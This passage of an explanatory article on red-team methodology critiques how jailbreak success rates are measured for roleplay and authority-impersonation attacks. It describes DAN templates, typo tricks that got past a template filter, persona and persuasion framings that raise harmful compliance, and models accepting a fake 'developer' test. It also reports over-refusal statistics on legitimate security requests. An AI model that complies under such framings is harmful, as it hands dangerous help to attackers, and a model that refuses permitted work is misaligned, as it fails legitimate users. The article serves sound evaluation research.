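The lift is at most 99.1 points, and the average may be somewhat lower because 99.4% is the highest rate that Struppek and colleagues report. The ratio is over 300, but it depends almost entirely on how many of the rare direct successes the researchers happened to see.

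The MLCommons results also suggest that a low rate of unsafe replies to direct requests is a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Models rarely gave unsafe replies when Maple and colleagues asked directly about indiscriminate weapons, but this category had one of the two largest increases in unsafe replies under attack. Developers may have trained most heavily on plain requests in the most dangerous areas, which would explain this pattern, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

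### Llama Scout: an 80% rate that is not a direct baseline

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, appear to describe the opposite case. They tested Meta's Llama Scout on 68 goals covering harmful content and bias. Prompts with no transformation succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 100% for prompts in a roleplay wrapper and 75% for prompts in Base64. They conclude from the 80% rate that the model has "fundamental safety alignment gaps".

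However, even the attacks with "no transformation" were more than direct requests. All 674 attacks in the study used one of three algorithms in which a second model rewrites the request in response to refusals or leads up to it over several turns. The attacks averaged between 11 and 12 attempts each, for a total of 7,727. The paper attributes one of the successes without a transformation to the algorithm's refinement of the prompt. The 80% is therefore the success rate of an adaptive attack, and the success rate of direct requests to Llama Scout could be far lower.

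Sending each of the 68 goals unaltered 11 times would have provided a true baseline and added only about 750 attempts to the 7,727.

The 80% is still a baseline for the narrower question of how much a transformation adds to an attack that already adapts. Roleplay raised the rate by 20 points, to 100%, and Base64 lowered it by 5. Even this comparison is weak. Trying every goal with all three algorithms and all five transformation settings would have taken 1,020 attacks, but there were only 674, so some combinations are missing and the settings may not have been tested on the same goals. The paper also gives the rates by transformation without counts. If the attacks were divided evenly, each setting would have about 135, and the difference between 75% and 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

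The study may also overcount successes. It reports an overall success rate of 85%, but it classifies only 401 of the 674 attacks as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes, which together make 62%. It classifies the other 253 as refusals. The 85% matches the 573 attacks that received any severity rating, 152 of which had the lowest rating. Those 152 would exactly explain the difference if they were refusals that the study also counted as successes. The rates for each transformation may be too high for the same reason.

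All three researchers work at Dreadnode, which makes the red-teaming tool they used, and the case study was a demonstration of that tool. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate severity, and their tool lets a person correct the judge's labels.

### Requests that are too blatant or too mild

Even a properly measured direct rate can mislead if the requests are badly chosen. Some requests state a criminal purpose so blatantly that every model refuses them. A model that has only learned to react to alarming words will refuse them as reliably as one with better judgment, so the direct rate is near zero for both and is a poor guide to how they would treat a user who asks for the same thing in ordinary language. Blatant requests may partly explain the 1.5% in *Jailbreak Mimicry*, and so may training on AdvBench, which is public.

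Other requests are so mild that answering them is not a failure. One of the successes in the Llama Scout study was a job description for a software engineer that used gendered language. This may be worth correcting, but it is not the same kind of failure as writing ransomware, and a high direct rate made up of such cases would not be alarming.

The two kinds of request distort lift differently. In this invented example, a tester has 80 well-chosen requests and adds 20 bad ones:

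| Request set | Direct request | Roleplay | Lift in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 well-chosen requests | 5% | 25% | 20 | 5 |
| The same 80, plus 20 the model always refuses | 4% | 20% | 16 | 5 |
| The same 80, plus 20 the model always answers | 24% | 40% | 16 | 1.7 |

Requests that the model refuses in every form and requests that it always answers each reduce the lift in points by the same amount. The refused requests leave the ratio unchanged, but the answered ones cut it by two thirds and make the model look nearly five times as likely to answer a harmful request directly.

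### Screening the request set

Maple and colleagues screened for both problems. They sent about 12,000 prompts from an existing safety benchmark to 12 models. They kept a prompt only if at least two models gave an unsafe reply, which removed requests that nearly every model refuses. Within each harm category, they ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had replied safely and kept the top 75, which favored requests that most models recognize as harmful. Two people then chose 24 prompts per category, preferring short, direct and grammatical ones with a clearly harmful aim.

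They also left out the whole category of specialized advice on subjects such as law and medicine. Under the benchmark's rules, a model may answer these questions fully as long as it adds a disclaimer. A jailbreak could therefore only remove the disclaimer, which someone using a jailbreak would ignore anyway.

Because the researchers selected the prompts partly for having drawn unsafe replies, the 11.08% direct rate doesn't estimate how often models fail on harmful requests in general. The selection also depends on an automated judge, and the judges in the benchmark tended to label safe replies as unsafe. Two such errors would be enough for a blatant request to be selected, since the threshold was unsafe replies from at least 2 of 12 models. Every selected prompt therefore had a rate of at least 17% in screening, yet the eight models in the benchmark itself gave unsafe replies only 11% of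 the time. The screening models may have been less safe, but some prompts may also have been selected by chance or because the judge made a mistake.

The rule that at least two models must fail could also remove the most informative requests. If the screening models had all behaved like Kimi K3.1 Pro, hardly any of FAR.AI's requests would have passed the screening, although an attack got answers to almost all of them. If every model refuses a direct request, the tester should first try it in plainer, less alarming words, and then with a few strategies. She should keep the request if a strategy gets an answer, and can drop it if nothing does.

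At the other extreme, when most models answer a request, she should drop it only if the answers break no rule. Answers that break a rule show a real weakness that the models share, and dropping the request would hide it.

She should not screen requests with the models she plans to test, and she should publish how many requests each screening rule removed. If a large share of the requests was in doubt, she can report the direct rate and the lift with and without them.

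## Roleplay and fictional framing

Once a tester knows how often direct requests succeed, she can measure how much roleplay adds. The answer depends on what she counts as roleplay, because red-teamers use the word for three kinds of prompt. The chatbot that must not name the murderer can illustrate each of them:

- **Character prompt:** the reader asks the chatbot to speak as the retired detective.
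- **Story prompt:** the reader asks the chatbot to write an extra chapter in which the murderer confesses.
- **Unrestricted-system prompt:** the reader tells the chatbot that it is a different program, which has no secrets to keep.

Published categories group these differently. Giarrusso and colleagues separate fictional framing from role play, but their role play category covers both playing a criminal and playing an unfiltered AI. In their Sapienza results, all three fall into a single family.

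Each kind may weaken refusal for a different reason. Any character prompt creates competing objectives, but the choice of character also matters. A ruthless smuggler would be unlikely to refuse, so a model predicting what one would say is less likely to produce a refusal.

A story prompt makes the purpose of the request ambiguous. Crime novelists write about break-ins and poisonings, and a model that helps them has to judge how much technical detail a scene needs. An attacker asks for more detail than that, and the instructions are as usable in a character's dialogue as in a manual.

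Developers train the model to play a helpful assistant who refuses some requests. An unrestricted-system prompt tries to replace that character instead of offering an excuse for the request, and it often adds direct orders not to refuse. Some versions also claim that a special developer mode is on, which makes them similar to authority impersonation.

### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known prompt asking a model to play an unrestricted system is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which told ChatGPT to become an AI called DAN and repeated that DAN had no rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection dates from January 8, 2023. Longer versions soon added false claims about special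 modes and told ChatGPT to invent an answer if necessary.

The researchers took 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar jailbreaks, and tried each one five times on 390 forbidden questions. They repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5:

| GPT-3.5 version | Direct request | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
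| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The direct rate is high partly because many of the questions were mild. For example, the March version answered 97% of the direct questions about political lobbying. By November, the average template lowered the answer rate by about 31 points compared with asking directly.

The success rate of direct requests hardly changed, so OpenAI had not taught the model to judge these requests better. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions such as "what is 1 + 1" inside the templates that had stopped working, the November model refused those too. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the templates themselves. Putting typos in 10% of the words got around it, raising the best template's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

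The basic DAN prompts stopped spreading after October 2023. A tester who still uses such templates will mostly learn whether the developer has seen them before. If she wants to know how a model handles roleplay, she has to write new prompts.

### Why developers can't ban fiction

Training a model to refuse every request framed as fiction would avoid the problem, but it would also stop ordinary users from writing stories and playing games with the model. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, so a filter based on meaning would have trouble telling them apart.

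Some products also need a convincing villain. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests how well models keep to assigned roles, includes a game antagonist who must stay threatening. The model fails if it turns into a helpful assistant, or if it doesn't stop being threatening at once when a player signals real distress. No general rule about fiction can capture the right behavior, which is to stay in character until there is a reason not to.

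Current training may already make models worse at playing villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Judge models took points off for every line that didn't fit the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for heroes to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

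Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, but they did not compare the same model before and after it. The largest drop also came at the egoists, who are selfish rather than dangerous, so training models to be pleasant may matter more here than training them to refuse.

### The ARIA study

A small single-author study shows how much a strategy's success rate depends on its label. In *Roleplay jailbreaks beat persona injection ~4x in my automated red-team run (n=1,078)*, Jagarlamudi (2026) used a program called ARIA to try 77 prompt variants on each of 14 harmful behaviors. The study is not peer-reviewed. Its target, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a 2024 model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so the success rates don't show how current Claude models behave.

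ARIA sorted the prompts into ten strategies, three of which another tester might well call roleplay. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| ARIA's label | Variants | Runs | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 8 | 112 | 26 | 23.2% |
| Hypothetical | 9 | 126 | 13 | 10.3% |
| Persona | 7 | 98 | 6 | 6.1% |

For the same replies, the roleplay rate would be 15.2% if persona prompts counted as roleplay, and 13.4% if hypotheticals did too. Jagarlamudi mentions DAN and persona injection together, so the persona prompts probably asked the model to act as an unrestricted system. If so, their low rate makes sense, because developers had had more than a year to train against such prompts.

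The gap between 23.2% and 6.1% is too large to attribute to chance if every run is independent, but the runs come from only eight roleplay prompts and seven persona prompts. One unusually effective roleplay prompt could have produced half of the 26 successes.

The study also reports no success rate for direct requests, so we can't calculate how much each strategy improved on simply asking. This matters because three cybersecurity topics, such as explaining ransomware, produced 74 of the 130 successes across all strategies, and Claude may have been willing to explain them to anyone who asked. Jagarlamudi is confident about the comparison between strategies but less confident about the absolute rates.

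### Which part of the prompt does the work

A roleplay prompt usually contains more than a role. It may describe a setting, and it often ends with rules about how to answer. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, separated these parts. They wrote four roleplay prompts and divided each one into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, then tested every combination with 457 harmful requests. These are the average rates of harmful answers for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

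| Parts added to the request | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

Separately, the three parts raised the rate by about 4, 5 and 12 points. Together they raised it by 66 points, compared with about 22 if their effects had simply added up. The persona's contribution ranged from 4 points on its own to 31 when the scenario was already in the prompt. Because a persona's effect depends on the rest of the prompt, a tester who reports a figure for it should say what else the prompt contained.

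The closing instructions were the strongest part on their own, although they need not involve roleplay. Without a persona, the other two parts still reached 65.8%. Much of the effect attributed to roleplay in a table may therefore come from instructions about the form of the answer, which a tester could add to any strategy.

All four prompts used professional settings, such as military intelligence or academic threat analysis, so the experiment doesn't cover stories in the ordinary sense. The models are also small and no longer new.

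Few other recent measurements isolate roleplay from other framings. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compared four ways of phrasing malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent retrieves. Persona phrasing succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, a claim of authority in 12, a helpful tone in 11 and neutral wording in 5. Chance could easily explain the difference between 15 and 12. The "persona" label is a problem here too, since the phrasing told the agent it had entered a new operating mode and gave it no character to play.

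### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programs, measures how far a model moves from its default character when it plays a part. It compares characters in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) using the models' activations, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text as a model processes it.

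The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions under five versions of the instructions. A judge model removed replies in which the model hadn't really played the part. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies for each character, and did the same for the model's ordinary assistant replies. The Assistant Axis is the assistant's average minus the average of all the characters. A model's position along this direction measures how close it is to its default character.

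Lu and colleagues tested models with 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the question came without a persona. Each persona suited its question (an eco-extremist, for instance, received a question about disrupting businesses), so the comparison can't separate the effect of roleplay in general from the effect of playing a character suited to the question.

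In another experiment, Qwen first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the default assistant character, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default character seems to make harmful answers possible, while the new character's traits affect how often they occur.

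Models also drifted from their default assistant persona without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near it when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The most recent user message predicted well how close a model was to this persona. When Qwen played a broker who arranged insider trading, ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back towards the assistant persona, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

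Models may be less stable in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, including both reasoning and non-reasoning models. However, it measured changes in identity and tone, which don't necessarily lead to harmful answers.

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer of the network, they replace the activation *h* with

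*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where *v* is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it and *τ* is the minimum. If the position is above *τ*, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it back up to *τ*. They set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, close to the assistant's own average.

Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona attacks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Given the starting rates, roughly 26 to 35% of the attacks would still succeed. The researchers also chose the best setting using the same evaluations they report, so the reduction may be overstated.

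The benchmarks don't test playing a character, the ability that capping seems most likely to damage. In one case study, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker but suggested legal alternatives. A developer of games or writing tools would need far more evidence than one case study. Lu and colleagues also didn't test any frontier or reasoning models.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

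A model might answer a harmful roleplay prompt because the story keeps it from detecting the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. To distinguish these cases, Chowdhury and colleagues compared activations for harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topic, then measured how much of the difference remained under roleplay.

When roleplay removed the refusal, the difference kept 75 to 80% of its usual strength where the model processed the request, but only 9 to 14% at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, 26 to 30% remained there. These figures suggest that the model still detects the harm but that this information has less influence on how it starts its answer.

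Part of this contrast arises because such models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after the request can't change how the model processed the request. The stronger evidence is that adding the missing difference back at the start of the reply restored refusal, in some settings in every case. Related changes also increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, which would be unacceptable in a product.

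Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, reach a similar conclusion by adding a "compliant persona" direction to a model's activations. This cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the replies became incoherent or only partly harmful. Removing the direction at the layer where it was added brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this largely undid the researchers' own change. A more informative test, removing it two layers later, restored 85.9%. The experiment used no roleplay prompts, so it shows that a persona direction can suppress refusal, but not that stories do so in the same way.

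The compliant direction was nearly unrelated to the Assistant Axis, so a model may become more compliant without moving far from its default character. Monitoring only the axis could miss this change.

### Writing a matched control for roleplay

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) also distinguishes harm from strategy, calling them goal and framing. A roleplay test needs two controls, one that varies the goal while holding the framing constant and one that does the reverse.

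A matched control removes the story and keeps everything else the same. If the chatbot still names the murderer, the story did not cause it to do so.

The other control is the same story with a harmless request. The retired detective might tell his friend which town the case took place in, if that is on the book's cover. The harmless question should match the forbidden one in topic, grammar and kind of answer, and differ only in whether the answer is forbidden. The tester should also ask it without the story, to check that the model normally answers it.

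Here are three invented models, with the share of requests that each one answers:

| | Harmful, plain | Harmful, in the story | Harmless, plain | Harmless, in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 3% | 40% | 98% | 97% |
| Model D | 3% | 4% | 98% | 35% |
| Model E | 3% | 4% | 98% | 96% |

Model C is vulnerable to the story. Model D refuses the story whatever it contains, much as GPT-3.5 did with the old templates in November 2023. Model E handles both requests correctly. A tester who left out the harmless requests would rate D and E as equally good.

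The harmless control can also show whether roleplay makes a model less cautious in general. In tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, Gemma refused 18.1% of the harmless counterparts to one set of requests when they were asked directly, but less than 1% in each of the four roleplay prompts. Part of roleplay's effect on Gemma was therefore to reduce refusals of harmless and harmful requests alike.

Small mistakes in the prompts can distort these comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues found that one of their "harmless" requests was still harmful and another was garbled, so a second person should read every pair. In their first round of tests, the plain prompts to Llama and Qwen included a system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, which could account for some of the measured effect. They kept the system message constant when they tested the separate parts.

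A tester can also check whether the character matters by changing only the character. She could replace the talkative detective with a priest who has sworn to keep the murderer's confession secret. If the priest gives the name as often as the detective does, playing almost any part is enough to weaken the refusal. If he keeps quiet, much of the effect came from the detective's personality.

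## Authority impersonation

In authority impersonation, the user claims to be somebody else or to have somebody else's permission, whereas in roleplay the user asks the model to be somebody else. A reader trying to get the murderer's name from the chatbot that must not reveal it might claim a credential by saying she is the novel's copy-editor. She might claim an endorsement by writing that the author told her the chatbot would help. She could also pose as the publisher's technical staff and announce that the rule about the murderer no longer applies.

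These claims are evidence about different things. A credential bears on why the user wants the answer and how she is likely to use it. An endorsement is about someone else's opinion, and the endorser's fame is weak evidence about the user. A real message from the developer or an administrator would change the rules. The privilege escalation family of Giarrusso and colleagues covers fake messages of this kind, as well as claims that the model has already been jailbroken and requests typed in capitals to look like orders.

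### What a model can infer from a claim

A model usually sees only text, so it can't check any of these claims. False developer claims should be the easiest to handle, because real developers rarely need to make them in a chat message. They can change the system prompt instead, and models are trained to follow it over anything the user writes. The publisher loses almost nothing if the chatbot ignores a real engineer's claim in the chat.

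Claimed credentials are harder to handle because many of the people who mention them are honest. Nurses ask about lethal doses, and security engineers ask about malware. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) includes a survey with 95 valid responses, in which 66.3% of respondents said a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The respondents judged legitimacy themselves, and the survey doesn't measure how often such refusals happen, but it suggests that many users have experienced one.

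An unverified credential proves little about a user's intent. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model about the lethal dose of a medicine, and 20 of them mean harm. Of the 980 honest users, 300 say they work in health care, and 12 of the 20 who mean harm falsely say the same. Then 2% of all users mean harm, compared with nearly 4% (12 of 312) of those who claim a credential. The share is higher because people who mean harm have more reason to make the claim, but 96% of those who make it are honest. A model that refused all of them would turn away 300 honest users to stop 12 others, who could ask again without the claim.

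How a model should respond to a claimed credential depends mainly on how much harm the answer could do. For the most dangerous requests, the model shouldn't answer because of an unverified credential, no matter how many honest people offer one. For milder requests, it can often answer whether or not the user claims a credential. The difficult cases lie in between, where a tester has to know what the developer intended before calling an answer a failure.

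### The Wharton pilot

The best-known experiments on authority come from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs. The pilot, reported in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested whether seven principles of persuasion that work on people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers used two requests that the model often refused, one for an insult and one for instructions to make a restricted drug. For each request and principle, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a matched control prompt that did not. They ran each prompt 1,000 times, giving 28,000 conversations. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive prompts.

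The authority prompt was an endorsement. The user reported that a famous AI developer had promised the model's help, while in the control the promise came from an unknown man with no knowledge of AI. The control for another principle was simply the plain request, so the pilot also provides a direct baseline:

| Request | Plain request | Endorsed by a non-expert | Endorsed by a famous expert |
|---|---|---|---|
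| Insult | 18.8% | 31.9% | 72.4% |
| Restricted drug | 0.7% | 4.7% | 95.2% |

Even the non-expert's endorsement raised compliance a little, so part of the effect came from the framing of the request. Most of it came from changing the endorser, which added about 41 points for the insult and 91 for the drug. However, in the control, the user said that the endorser knew nothing about AI. If that remark lowered compliance, as it may have, the comparison overstates the effect of the expert's name. A more neutral control would have cited a friend without mentioning what the friend knew.

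On their web page about the pilot, Meincke and colleagues describe the model as 65% more likely to comply under authority. The average compliance rate over the two requests rose from 18.3% to 83.8%, an increase of 65.5 percentage points, or more than fourfold.

The pilot's results also depended heavily on wording. Compliance with the drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the seven controls, none of which was meant to persuade. The 99.9% came from a control that complimented humanity and asked for a favor. The pilot used only one pair of prompts for each principle and request, so 1,000 repetitions give a precise estimate for that wording but not for authority in general. The judge, another language model, checked only whether the reply did what the user had asked, not whether the chemistry was correct.

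When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect of persuasion was about 28 percentage points, compared with 39 for the original insult and drug. In a follow-up on the larger GPT-4o, they found a rise in the success rate from 23% to 33%, but they had excluded 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12 of these, the control prompt already succeeded every time, and in the other 10, neither the control nor the persuasion prompt ever succeeded. Persuasion can't have raised the rate in any of the 22, so including them would bring the average increase below 6 points.

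### The 2026 study

The larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are the smaller models in their companies' ranges. All three ran with reasoning switched on, so they worked through the request before answering.

Every request asked for help making a regulated substance. The researchers took candidates from US government lists, grouped them by type of drug, and tested each one without persuasion. They then drew one substance from each of six groups, excluding any that the models always refused or always helped with. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompts (persuasive and control), for a total of 126,000.

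Because newer models often give part of an answer, the judge sorted replies into three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance, a reply that named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and a substantive method with such details counted as full compliance. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the judge's ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, who checked 70 conversations.

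Overall compliance rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with persuasion. Dolan describes the 35.3% as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests that it includes partial answers. If so, an ASR that counted only full answers would be lower. Some partial answers may even be what the developer wanted, since OpenAI trains its models from GPT-5 onwards to give the safe part of an answer.

The averages for the seven principles were:

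| Principle | What the prompt added | Control | Persuasion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has made an effort for the model | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
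| Social proof | Many others ask the same thing | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A family member asks | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. This is good evidence that these models respond to social cues, but much weaker evidence about which cues matter most. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking because the effects varied with how they worded each principle. Compliance with the control prompts also varied, from 19% to 57% on the same substances and models, so wording changes that were not meant to persuade affected compliance more than mentioning the famous scientist did.

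Averages over models and substances also hide large differences. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one substance rose from 6% to 66% with the family-member prompt. The average rise for the principle behind that prompt was 22 points.

### What the authority result measures

The authority prompt cast the model as a student in a scene with a famous scientist and a stranger, and the scientist asked the question. In the control, the stranger asked it. The real user did not claim to be a scientist in either version. The prompt therefore combined authority with roleplay. The scene was the same in both versions, but the scientist might have more or less influence outside it.

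The comparison between the scientist and the stranger is also complicated by fame, since the scientist is well known as well as an expert. The family-member prompt used a very similar scene but replaced the stranger with the model's sister, and compliance rose by 22 points even though the prompt gave her no expertise. Perhaps the models gave more help to anyone who wasn't a stranger. Replacing the scientist with a famous singer would help to separate expertise from familiarity.

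The plain question, which is the control in the researchers' example for commitment, had an average compliance rate of 47%. That is 12 points higher than the rate with the famous scientist, so an attacker would not, on average, benefit from using this prompt instead of simply asking. To judge whether the models defer to famous scientists, the relevant comparison is with the matched control, in which a stranger replaces the scientist. Compliance was 10 points higher with the scientist than with the stranger.

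The 10-point difference may not hold for other ways of invoking authority, because the researchers describe only one pair of prompts for each principle. Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 9,000 conversations on each side, the margin of error for that pair of prompts would be about 1.3 points if the conversations were independent.

The researchers excluded requests that models always refused, which raised the baseline, so 25% or 35% is not an estimate of how often these models help with regulated drugs in general. The exclusion was reasonable because persuasion can't show an effect where the rate is stuck at 0% or 100%. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), for example, Qwen3-4B, a very small model, requested an action that its user hadn't approved in every trial across 60 pairs, with or without an appeal to authority. It never made an unsupported claim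 of verification in either condition. The lack of a difference on both measures doesn't establish that authority has no effect.

The 10-point rise would probably be smaller for requests that models nearly always refuse. Going from 25% to 35% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.6. If the famous scientist had the same effect on the odds for a request with a 1% baseline, the compliance rate would rise to about 1.6%. Nobody has shown that this multiplier stays constant, but assuming it does is more cautious than adding 10 points to every baseline.

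Persuasion had an effect of 16 points in this study, down from 39 in the pilot. Meincke and colleagues note that the pilot used a smaller model without reasoning and included an easier request, the insult. Because both changed at once, we can't tell how much of the drop was due to reasoning. The newer models sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning, and Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance plummets when this happens. To avoid this, they had to make some prompts subtler, for example by burying the time limit in a long list of dull information. The 16-point effect was therefore measured with prompts adapted to these models, and a clumsy claim of authority could easily do worse than no claim.

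### When claiming permission makes refusal more likely

Some evidence of this effect comes from honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false refusal.

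The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned permission or a defensive role, such as being on the competition's defending team, and 11.6% of the others. The prompts with such claims may also have concerned more sensitive tasks. To check this, Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove the claims, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models may have learned that attackers often falsely claim permission.

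The evidence comes from a small sample. The published percentages imply that only about 130 of the 2,390 prompts contained a claim, so the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% amounts to about ten prompts. If the researchers resubmitted only the refused prompts, as their description suggests, some might have gotten an answer the second time even without rewording. They should have resubmitted the original wording as a control. The percentages also imply that the study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined a claim of permission with words such as "exploit", comes from about five refusals out of ten prompts.

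The researchers also identified the claims by searching for keywords, including "authorized" and "training", which can appear in a prompt that makes no such claim. The models date from 2024. The result is a good reason to test current models for this effect, but not to assume that they have it.

Newer models may need less persuading to answer security questions. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sent 50 security questions to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The purpose or the user's permission was unclear in these questions, yet the models fully answered 75.3% of them at baseline. The study varied the conversation before the question, not the user's claims, but a claim of permission could raise that baseline by at most about 25 percentage points.

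Its questions came from a public forum, and real questions often contain authority claims. In one, the user said the target was their own website, but three security experts still decided that a model should refuse because the user wanted to get around a limit on login attempts. A tester who uses such questions as base requests has to remove these claims first. Otherwise the direct requests will already include authority claims, and the measured effect of adding another will be too small.

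### Claiming to be the developer

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested what happens when a user claims to have built the model. It staged conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. All five rejected the claim on its own, and either explained that they couldn't verify it or continued to withhold internal information.

The researchers then asked each model to write a test that only a real developer could pass. Claude refused because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but said that good answers would prove knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer. The answers combined public information about the models with detailed engineering explanations. The three models had no record to compare them with and judged only whether they were plausible.

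The models did not visibly give the user more access after accepting the false identity. Llama still refused requests for passwords and server details, although it began to claim that it could see its own internal settings. The evidence is weaker for Qwen and Mistral. Abbas and Xu asked them whether the verdict changed anything, and both answered no, but a model's description of its own behavior is not a test of that behavior. A stronger experiment would send the same harmful requests before and after the verdict and compare the ASRs. It would also repeat the conversations, since a single staged conversation with each model can't show how often this happens.

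The mistake could still do damage in a larger system. Suppose an AI agent summarizes its conversations for later use and writes down that the user is a verified developer. Another part of the system may then treat the note as fact and allow an action that the model would have refused. Abbas and Xu recommend that the system take the user's identity only from a login or a similar external check, and that nothing the model writes be able to change it.

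### How to test a false credential

The Wharton studies tested an endorsement and an imagined scene with a famous scientist, and Campbell and colleagues studied honest claims. Testing whether a false professional credential gets harmful answers from a model requires a different design.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) added a short statement of the user's profession to each question, using either a relevant profession or, as a control, random ones from other fields. In nearly every case, the relevant profession scored higher on an internal measure of how much expertise the model attributed to the user. The study didn't measure refusals, but the same pairs would be useful for that, because the two statements differ only in whether the profession is relevant.

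*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) adds the question of proof. Its design compares requests with no claim of authorization, a claim marked as unverified, the same claim after the mark has been lost, and a verified claim. Combining the two designs gives four versions of the question to the detective-novel chatbot:

| Version | What the chatbot receives |
|---|---|
| No claim | The question alone |
| Irrelevant credential | The question, from a user who says she is a dentist |
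| Relevant credential | The question, from a user who says she is the copy-editor |
| Confirmed credential | The copy-editor's question, with a system prompt confirming that she has logged in as staff |

The difference between the copy-editor and dentist results is the effect of a relevant credential, and the difference between the dentist and no-claim results is the effect of mentioning any profession. The second effect could be negative if the chatbot has learned to distrust people who introduce themselves. The version with a confirmed credential shows whether the chatbot treats proof differently from an assertion.

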